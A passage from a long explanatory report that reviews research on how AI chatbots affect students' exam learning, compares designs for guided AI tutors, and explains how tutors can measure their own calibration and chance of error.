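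The largest study of this harm, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, nearly all the secondary students in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of exam results, starting in September 2022, and records from a homework platform showing when students opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had started using AI. About 80% had started by then, mostly with general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

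Students decided for themselves whether to use AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could mislead. The researchers compared changes over time instead. For students who started in a given month, the estimated effect is

(change in users' average score since the month before they started) − (change in never-users' average score over the same period)

All scores are percentages of the average among students not using AI. If users go from 100 to 82 while never-users go from 100 to 102, the estimated effect is −20%. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Their average exam scores were only about 0.2% apart beforehand.

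| Outcome | Average over all months since starting | Once the effect had built up |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% (after 6–10 months) |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes (after 6–10 months) |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −13% | −20% (after 6–10 months) |
| Zhongkao, the senior-high entrance exam | −7% | −24% (after two years or more) |
| Gaokao | −7% | −18% (after two years or more) |

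Homework time fell from 64 minutes per assignment to about 45. The loss on monthly exams grew for about six months and then levelled off.

The figures of 18% and 24% for the entrance exams apply only to students who had used AI for at least two years. The average loss among all AI users was about 7% on each exam. Strömberg and colleagues explain the difference by what the exams cover. An entrance exam tests several years of material, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

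The study doesn't give raw gaokao marks. If the average non-user scored 450 out of 750, a loss of 7% would be about 32 marks and a loss of 18% would be 81. Either loss is far larger than the estimated 1.5 marks out of 720 that a NEET student would lose because of a tutor's errors.

Students who reported using AI for an hour a week or less lost 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The top third of students, by their scores before AI, lost 24%, and the bottom third lost 16%. The larger loss among top students is a concern for competitive exams because they are the students most likely to be competing for places.

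Students in the senior grades lost 17%, compared with 24% for younger students. Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and used AI less. The average loss was 27% in the social sciences, 22% in mathematics and the sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese.

### Homework outsourcing

The researchers couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from how long students took on their homework. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The researchers therefore counted AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing fully. By this definition, 58% of AI users were outsourcing. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were outsourcing and 50% were outsourcing fully.

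These students got very low exam scores but high homework scores, about what chatbots of the time would have got on similar problems. Students who do well on homework normally do well in exams too, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and they scored higher on homework. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they weren't simply the strongest students.

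That doesn't prove AI is harmless to anyone who keeps working. Students who kept up their homework time may have had stricter parents or been better at using AI to learn. The comparison also leaves out the hardest workers. After six months, no AI user was spending more than 65 minutes on an assignment, barely above the average for non-users. Non-users who spent longer than that tended to get the highest exam scores.

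Lost homework time alone probably can't explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Students in the county spend 42 to 44 hours a week studying, including 35 in class, and AI users cut their homework by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, only 5% or 6% of that total. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that an hour of solving problems teaches more than an average hour of study, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource smaller weekday tasks too. Students who skip practice may also find later lessons harder to follow. These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them.

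### Doubts about the size of the effect

Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop that large would put an average student below about nine in ten of the others. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the drop extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. For comparison, he cites a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria that found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

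Strömberg and colleagues say the figure is so large partly because they averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. High and low scores in different subjects partly cancel out, so the averages vary only about half as much as scores in one subject. Measured against the spread of single-subject scores, the effects are about half as large. In mathematics the loss is 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

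This explanation raises another problem. If scores in each subject have standard deviation *σ*, and scores in any two subjects have correlation *r*, the average over *n* subjects has standard deviation

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

With seven subjects, this is half of *σ* only if *r* is about 0.13, which would mean that a student's physics score barely predicts their chemistry or mathematics score. School marks usually correlate much more strongly. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging seven subjects would reduce the standard deviation by only about a fifth. Differences in difficulty between teachers' monthly exams could weaken the correlation, but the ratio is similar for the entrance exams, which are the same for everyone in a grade. There may be an innocent explanation, but the study doesn't give one.

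The starting dates are also doubtful. In June 2025, students had to recall when they first used AI, which in some cases was almost three years earlier. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers don't know whether the students did. If many students had given dates that were too late, their scores would seem to fall before they started using AI, but the data show no such fall. Dates that were too early would make the effect seem to build up more slowly than it did.

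Neither kind of mistake explains the earliest results. The study estimates a loss of about 25% in early 2023 among students who said they had started using AI five months before, in autumn 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and students in mainland China needed a VPN to reach it. Doubao launched in August 2023. A few students may have found an older text generator, but it is unlikely to have done their homework well enough to cause such a loss. Chance may explain some of the loss, because few students reported starting so early. Something other than AI may also have lowered their scores.

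The same doubt applies to the two largest entrance-exam losses, 18% and 24%, because the students with those losses said they had started by June 2023, before Doubao existed.

Demombynes raises a different objection, that the study may attribute to AI some losses caused by parents' absence. Many parents in parts of China move away for work, and their children's results often suffer. Some of those children may also turn to AI. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students not using AI saw their average fall by more than 20% over six months, so such large drops are almost unknown without it. Demombynes accepts that shocks of this kind can't explain the whole result, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated.

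Another weakness of the entrance-exam estimates is that the researchers can't check whether AI users were already falling behind, because each student sits the exam once. They can check this for the monthly exams, where they have scores from before and after each student started using AI. For the entrance exam, they used the last monthly exam before a student started using AI as the baseline, although it is a different and easier kind of exam.

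They also made a simpler comparison, which doesn't need the starting dates, between users and non-users in the same class who had similar backgrounds and 2022 scores. The users scored 5.2% lower on the zhongkao and 5.3% lower on the gaokao, or about a third of a standard deviation. Students who lost motivation after 2022 and then turned to AI could still account for part of this gap, but a loss of about 5% is the most believable of the study's entrance-exam figures.

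### A Turkish trial with two chatbots

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because students don't choose whether to use AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam whose problems each closely matched one they had practised.

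The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest had only their notes and textbook. These are the average marks out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without help |
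|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Compared with students who had a textbook, students using the GPT Base chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam afterwards. Students using GPT Tutor, the better chatbot, scored 127% higher in practice but showed no clear difference on the exam.

Strömberg and colleagues describe their 20% loss as comparable to this 17%, but the Turkish exam was so hard that a 17% loss was only about five marks out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. The Chinese loss in mathematics was about four times as large in standard deviations. Months of daily use could do more damage than a few sessions, but the Turkish result gives little support for an effect as large as the Chinese one.

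### Wrong answers or missed practice

GPT-4 was often wrong in the Turkish trial. The researchers put each of the 57 practice problems to GPT Base ten times, using the message students had sent most often, "What is the answer?" It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic mistake 8% of the time. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, noted that these errors may have contributed to the lower exam scores.

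Students seem to have copied many of the answers. On practice problems that GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base users scored an estimated 36 or so marks higher (out of 100) than students with only a textbook, but about 9 marks lower on problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method.

If the errors had also taught students something false, the exam loss should be larger on problems that match the ones GPT-4 got wrong. Bastani and colleagues estimated this. In marks out of 100, the effect of GPT Base on an exam problem was

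−3.5 − 2.9 × L − 9.9 × A

where *L* is the share of GPT-4's answers to the matching practice problem that used a wrong method, and *A* is the share with an arithmetic mistake. With no errors at all, students would still lose 3.5 marks. At the average error rates they lose

3.5 + 2.9 × 0.42 + 9.9 × 0.08 ≈ 5.5 marks

On these estimates, errors account for a little over a third of the loss. The other 3.5 marks presumably come from missed practice. Bastani and colleagues likewise conclude that students lost marks mainly because they used the chatbot as a crutch.

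The split is quite uncertain, though. The estimate of 3.5 has a standard error of 2.7, so the data are also consistent with no loss from a chatbot that is always right. Arithmetic mistakes also seem to do more harm than wrong methods, which is strange because a student is more likely to reuse a method. The results for GPT Tutor don't settle the question, because it differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding the answers.

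The Chinese data suggest that exam scores fell because students missed practice. Homework scores rose by 18%, so the chatbots must have been right most of the time. The drop in exam scores five months after students started using chatbots shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting. More accurate chatbots may also have helped, but they didn't eliminate the drop.

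Today's strongest models make few mistakes in school mathematics, so a repeat of the Turkish trial would have far fewer errors to blame.

### Faster homework on an American platform

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in ten years of records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's mathematics platform. They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems were much harder to hand over to a chatbot because they require the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

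Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students. Fifth-graders, who presumably had less access to chatbots, showed no clear change.

To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers used a separate ALEKS test that places new college students in mathematics courses. Some students take it in a supervised test centre and others at home. The time spent on word problems fell by 12% in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. It would have fallen in both if students had really become quicker.

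The change in correct answers matters more for learning. In supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a student with a 60% chance would drop to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same student's chance to about 74%. A candidate who takes mock exams at home with a chatbot open could therefore see their scores rise while learning less.

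The evidence on learning is much weaker than the evidence on time. It comes from 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers never observed anyone using AI. The homework records and the placement tests also come from different groups of students, so the study can't show that the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later got answers wrong. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which explains their access to the data and gives them an interest in the platform's reputation.

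### A trial in which AI helped

AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of that half did. Everyone then took a short test without help. A week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay.

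Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead of the others, who averaged 50%, although this gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first gain may be a little too high because students with access to AI broke the test rules more often. It fell to 0.15 standard deviations when the researchers left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules. Nobody seems to have broken them in the second session.

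The researchers also read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. The table compares, in standard deviations, each group with the students without AI.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it, mainly for explanations | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
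| Had it do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later they had no advantage left. The bottom row is weak evidence, because it covers only about seven people (9% of the AI users) and students chose how to use AI. The middle row is more encouraging. Students who had AI do some of the writing but also asked for explanations seem to have learned at least as much as those with no AI.

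Time probably explains much of the difference from the Chinese study. At Middlebury, students worked for nearly the full 35 minutes with or without AI, though those with AI spent slightly less of that time writing and slightly more reading and searching. In the Chinese county, students could stop when they finished their homework, and AI let them stop 19 minutes earlier. Students may learn more per minute with AI but still learn less overall if they study for less time.

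The tests also measured different skills. The Middlebury students mostly had to remember and explain facts about a new topic, which is closer to NEET biology than to JEE mathematics, where candidates have to solve problems they haven't seen before. The Middlebury students were academically strong, averaging 1386 on the SAT, and a proctor was in the room.

### The retracted meta-analysis

*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* has retracted a 2025 paper by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The paper combined 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and reported an average learning gain of 0.867 standard deviations, which was the most favourable figure in this debate for about a year.

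Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) summarises a critique of the paper by two researchers, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic. They found that the paper's own chart of results implied an average nearer 0.5. The paper also included a study that was itself retracted, several it mislabelled, and others that were too small or reported implausibly large gains. Many of the studies hadn't properly controlled for other differences between students who used ChatGPT and those who didn't.

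The retraction rules out using the 0.867 figure or any argument that depends on it. It doesn't show that AI harms learning or discredit every study that Wang and Fan included. Contractor and Reyes provide a better average. They combined 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That is less than a quarter of the retracted figure. Their average isn't an estimate for ordinary chatbots, because many experiments in this field test tutors that researchers designed to help students learn, such as one in a Harvard physics course.

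### Why the loss is hard to notice

Students are poor judges of whether AI has helped them learn. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, but they hadn't. At Middlebury, the students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

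Teachers may not notice either. Homework scores rise while learning falls, and each subject teacher in the Chinese county saw only one of a student's exam results. A 20% drop in a single subject isn't especially unusual. It happened in about 4% of the monthly records of students who didn't use AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average by only 3.4% by June 2024, because few students were using it yet, and by 9.9% a year later.

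JEE and NEET candidates may be less tempted to outsource whole assignments than the students in the Chinese county. Teachers there marked the homework, so students could benefit from handing in a chatbot's answers, but candidates working through past papers at home gain nothing by faking their scores. They are more likely to try a problem for two minutes, get stuck and ask for the full solution. They lose some practice that way too, though less, and none of these studies measures how much harm it does.

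## Tutors designed to keep students working

A candidate who has spent two minutes on the falling-ball problem and got nowhere needs some help, but probably not the whole solution. Developers have tried several ways of giving partial help, with mixed results.

### How the designs work

The most common design, which educators call scaffolding, gives hints before answers, as the study modes in general chatbots do. For the ball problem, the tutor might first ask the student to choose a positive direction and write down the acceleration with its sign. If the student chooses upward as positive and writes +10, the tutor asks which way gravity pulls. It moves on to the equation only after the student corrects the sign.

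Other tutors keep the chat closed until the student submits an answer, then respond to that answer. This stops students from pasting in a problem without reading it, though they can get past the requirement by typing a random number.

A developer can also limit how early or how often students get help. NUMI, a mathematics platform that researchers built for American middle schools, has a "Help me get started" button that shows two possible first steps, one based on a plausible misconception. A student who uses the button has to attempt two more questions before it comes back.

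Tutoring software can put a checked, teacher-written solution into the model's instructions, where the student can't see it, so that the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Most tutors that researchers have tested combine these solutions with hints, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Help after a mistake

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested what a tutor should do after a student makes a mistake. The researchers recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write an equation for a rectangular fence with one side missing, and gave them three practice problems about other fences. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing and leaves a 10-foot gap for a gate, so the equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Everyone had to submit an equation before getting feedback, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds.

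One group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw an explanation that was the same for everybody. A third group saw the equation, that explanation, and two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own error. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor that used the same model. The tutor had the correct equation but asked smaller questions until the participant fixed the mistake. If the mistake remained after six replies, the tutor gave the answer. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500 for the daycare problem. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then asked whether the gate took up the whole side, and the participant got it right.

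Everyone then took a test without help. The first column of results covers harder versions of the practice problems.

| Feedback | Test score | Practice time (minutes) | "The feedback was helpful" (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Generic and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 5.0 |

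In one experiment, people who got personalised explanations scored slightly lower than people who got generic ones, though the difference could easily be chance. Explanations also didn't reliably improve scores compared with giving only the answer, even though people rated them as more helpful. These results give little support to companies that advertise explanations adapted to each student. But the personalised group had to read both the generic and the personalised explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how a personalised explanation would do alone.

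The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the two explanation groups combined. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, which makes the result more credible, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The benefit didn't extend to a question that combined several skills or to the original missing-side problem.

Time is a bigger problem for exam candidates. In the 13.3 minutes that students took to do three problems with the Socratic tutor, someone who saw only the correct answers could have done almost six. The study doesn't show which approach would teach more in the same time. Asher and colleagues expect the Socratic tutor would do so for students with large gaps in their knowledge, but would have little advantage on problems that students can already solve.

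The tutor cost about 12 cents per participant, or 4 cents per problem. The per-problem cost is about twice what a JEET AI subscriber pays per question when asking 30 questions a day. Turning off the model's reasoning would have cut the cost by about 80%, but nobody has tested whether the tutoring would be as good.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger school trial that found a smaller benefit. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to use different versions of NUMI for one class period. Some versions had an AI tutor that guided students through their mistakes, while the others showed a worked solution. Some versions also required three right answers in a row before a student could move on.

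Without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule made students complete 4.6 more questions on the first exercise and raised the share who got three right in a row by 29 percentage points. A week later, they did no better on a test than students without the rule. Among students who had the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 points higher on the test question that matched the first exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant. A streak of right answers in an app doesn't prove that a candidate has learned the topic.

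### Making students wait

If students ask for help too early, a short delay might make them think first. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested this with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. The students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook for a multiple-choice test, and they earned money for each right answer. One group had only the text, a second also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after 10 minutes. The tutor used GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages from the course material before answering.

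Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, which could be chance. The researchers had expected waiting to help. The difference between the two AI groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), so the trial is better evidence that the delay didn't help than that it did harm.

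The students with unrestricted access still read the textbook, for 5.7 minutes on average before their first question, and they asked more questions as the session went on. The students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think these students had been saving up confusion they could otherwise have resolved while reading. Both AI groups were about equally confident afterwards, although only one had clearly learned more.

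But a delay is supposed to stop students from using AI to finish sooner, which they had little reason to do here, since everyone had to stay for the full 25 minutes with every other website blocked. As at Middlebury, the task was also closer to NEET biology than to JEE problem-solving. And a ten-minute delay is the same length whether or not the student is stuck. Requiring an attempt at each problem might work better, since the student then gets help as soon as there is a mistake to discuss.

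*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a longer trial in a university course on mathematical proofs. The researchers gave 75 students access to an AI support system earlier in the term than another 78. The early group scored higher on homework, with 100.5 against 95.9 on one assignment. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

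### The Harvard physics trial

The most impressive result for a guided tutor comes from Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes their trial, which covered lessons on surface tension and fluid flow for fewer than 200 students in an introductory physics course in autumn 2023. One week, a randomly chosen half studied one topic in class while the rest used an AI tutor in their rooms. The next week, the groups swapped for the other topic. Students took short tests before and after each lesson.

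Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. The class was a strong comparison because students there worked on problems together and got feedback rather than listening to a lecture. The tutor combined several of the designs. It had all the correct solutions, kept its replies to a few sentences, and revealed only one step at a time, after encouraging students to try it themselves. Kestin credits the teaching rules rather than the solutions, since other developers had supplied correct solutions without getting such good results. That may be right, but the trial compared the tutor with a class, not an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show which feature mattered.

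Harvard physics students probably resemble serious JEE candidates in ability and motivation, but they worked under quite different conditions. The researchers scheduled the tutoring sessions and supervised them over Zoom, while a candidate studying alone can skip a session or open another chatbot. The lessons also introduced new material and the tests came straight afterwards, whereas candidates spend months practising hard problems on topics they have already studied. Kestin told the reporter that the tutor seemed promising as a homework assistant for basic problems but not for advanced ones. The trial is therefore better evidence for using such a tutor to start a chapter than for using it on past papers.

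### Students who bypass the guidance

A hint helps only if the student works with it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined how often students do this in 9,490 chats from nine datasets. An AI model scored each student message from −1 (the student ignored the guidance and pursued their own request) to +1 (the student answered the tutor's question or tried the step it suggested). Human raters agreed with about 79% of the scores they reviewed.

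The average was between 0.59 and 0.80 in the four datasets that developers use to test how well tutors teach. Three of those datasets rely at least partly on simulated students. Among chatbots that gave hints to real university students, the average was 0.30 for one covering science and engineering and 0.36 for one covering English essays. It was about zero for two chatbots with no instructions to give hints. A tutor that does well in testing may therefore have been tested on students who are far more cooperative than its eventual users.

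Real students can be cooperative too. In one of the four test datasets, school students chatted with human tutors and averaged 0.76. Neagu and colleagues point out that students can ignore a chatbot's question without anyone finding it rude. The human tutors also led those chats and had younger students, which may help explain the difference.

Students can also ignore a tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's hint-giving tutor, in remedial mathematics sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. One student asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong.

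Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy practice without AI, based on earlier research. Opening the chat by default didn't noticeably change how much students used it. These students were behind in mathematics and had to attend the sessions, so exam candidates would probably ask for help more often. Candidates with 40 problems to finish might also be less patient with hints.

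The hardest problem for any guided tutor may be that students can always turn to a free chatbot that gives the answer. Most of the AI users in the Chinese county used general chatbots. Fischer and colleagues blocked other websites and the Harvard team supervised its sessions, so neither trial shows what students would do with DeepSeek open in another tab. Even in the Berlin laboratory, two participants kept the tutor or the textbook open during the test, and the researchers excluded them.

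Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing the guidance is sometimes reasonable. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they don't understand. The paper's scores can't distinguish these students from those avoiding work, because both get low marks for following the guidance. The argument seems right for a candidate reviewing a mock exam, who has already attempted every problem under time pressure and can learn from a full solution. It is much weaker for a candidate who asks for the solution before attempting the problem. A tutor that asks to see an attempt, then offers a choice between a hint and the full solution, would suit both candidates.

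### Which designs also reduce wrong explanations

Most of these designs protect practice without making the tutor more accurate.

| Design | Effect on lost practice | Effect on wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | Reduces it, if students follow the hints | None directly, since a hint can also be wrong |
| Attempt before help | Reduces it, if the attempt is genuine | Might help students notice errors, but untested |
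| Delayed or limited access | Unclear | None on accuracy |
| Checked solutions supplied to the model | None by itself | Reduces them for questions with a correct stored solution |
| A human approves each message | Depends on the human | Reduces them |

Students can miss out on practice even when a tutor is accurate. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant that had the solution to every problem and would give it on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and were less persistent than people who had worked alone. Even GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, which had correct solutions but withheld them, did no better than a textbook.

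Giving an AI tutor the solution doesn't guarantee that it will explain it correctly. GPT-4 made mistakes on the Munich statistics exam even though it had model solutions, and Herklotz and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same problem. Having a human tutor check each message, as in the LearnLM trial, catches more mistakes. The trial had 165 students, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. Oreopoulos and Low report that students in the AI-drafted sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. But paying tutors to check the messages removes much of the saving from using AI.

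Hints can make a wrong stored solution more harmful. Suppose the answer key for the ball problem says 1 second. If a tutor shows its solution, the student might see that this is impossible. A Socratic tutor with the same key would tell a student who correctly answered 5 seconds to look again, and might keep asking questions until the student gave up the correct method.

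## How a tutor can estimate its chance of being wrong

A Socratic tutor that has stored the wrong answer to the ball problem, 1 second, would do less harm if it had a good estimate of the chance that its answer was wrong. It could then warn the student or pass the question to a teacher. Developers can get such estimates in several ways, but the estimates tend to be too low on hard questions.

### Measuring calibration

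Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated tutor gives at 90% confidence, 90% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, *accuracy_b* is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and *confidence_b* is the group's average confidence. A perfect score is zero.

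Suppose a tutor answers 80 easy questions at 95% confidence and gets 76 right, then answers 20 hard ones at 90% confidence and gets 12 right. The easy group is 95% right, so its gap is zero. The hard group is only 60% right, so

ECE = 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.06

All of the error comes from the hard questions. A student who asks this tutor only hard questions therefore faces a gap of 0.30 between its confidence and its accuracy, five times the overall ECE of 0.06.

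ECE can also depend on how the answers are grouped. If the tutor had answered all 80 easy questions correctly, its ECE would be 0.10 with the easy and hard questions in separate groups and 0.02 with them combined, because underconfidence on the easy questions would cancel most of the overconfidence on the hard ones. Many studies divide confidence into ten equal ranges, which would normally put 90% and 95% in the same group.

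A tutor can have an ECE of zero without helping students tell which answers to doubt. The tutor in the example gets 88 of 100 questions right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 88% confidence, but students couldn't use those scores to find the 12 wrong answers. The Brier score and AUROC can help here. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

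| Confidence stated (easy, hard) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90% | 0.06 | 0.104 | 0.77 |
| 88%, 88% | 0 | 0.106 | 0.50 |
| 95%, 60% | 0 | 0.086 | 0.77 |

The tutor in the top row is as good as the one in the bottom row at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. Its developer could correct the confidence it displays by showing "60%" whenever the model outputs "90%", as long as the pattern holds for new questions. No similar correction would help the tutor in the middle row.

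### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for its chance of being wrong as a percentage. This takes a few extra tokens if the model includes the number with its answer. Asking afterwards takes another full response, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out.

When a model misjudges its chance of being wrong, it is typically overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about documents. The models routinely gave confidence levels of 90% to 100% but were right far less often, and GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in that range. The percentages also change with the wording of the request, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

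The confidence percentages that models state are coarse too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that, on one test, 61% of the percentages from reasoning models and 91% of those from simpler chat models were multiples of five. If a model rounds its confidence to 95%, a student can't tell whether the risk of error is 3% or 7%.

A developer can instead read the probabilities the model computes for each token. These cost almost nothing, but many companies don't let outside developers see them. They also measure how likely text is to come next, which can be very different from how likely the answer is to be right. Once a model has written "so t = 1 second", it will give the option "1 second" a probability near 100%, even if the working is wrong. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem in their analysis.

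Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that token probabilities could predict right answers when a model answered directly, but wrong answers when the same model reasoned first.

### Why repeated solutions agree on a mistake

A tutor can also have the model solve the question several times and use the share of solutions that agree as the confidence. If nine of ten solutions give an answer of 5 seconds, the confidence is 90%. Ten solutions take about ten times as much computation as one. This works well for catching random slips, since a model that drops a minus sign once probably won't drop it every time.

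This method fails when the model has a misconception. All ten solutions come from the same model, so they are no more independent than ten attempts by the same student. If the model treats the throw as downward in 90% of its attempts, about nine of the ten solutions will give 1 second, and the tutor will report 90% confidence in a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated mistake on the two-slit question was this kind of error.

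Taking a majority vote over more solutions can make the answer more likely to be wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 40% chance of giving the right one. A single attempt is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time, and a vote of 25 is wrong 85% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science questions, with votes of 64 solutions. Agreement among the first few solutions didn't show which questions were safe to vote on, though the researchers had hoped it would.

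When models reason, their wrong answers seem to agree more often. Althoubi collected 74,944 solutions from models with their reasoning mode switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Perhaps reasoning removes many of the random slips and leaves the misconceptions. Most current tutors reason before answering, so agreement among their solutions may be weaker evidence that an answer is right than it was for older models.

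### Separate checkers

A tutor can check its answer against a second model's, which takes roughly one more response. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The figures for physics could be quite different, because legal questions probably depend more on remembered facts.

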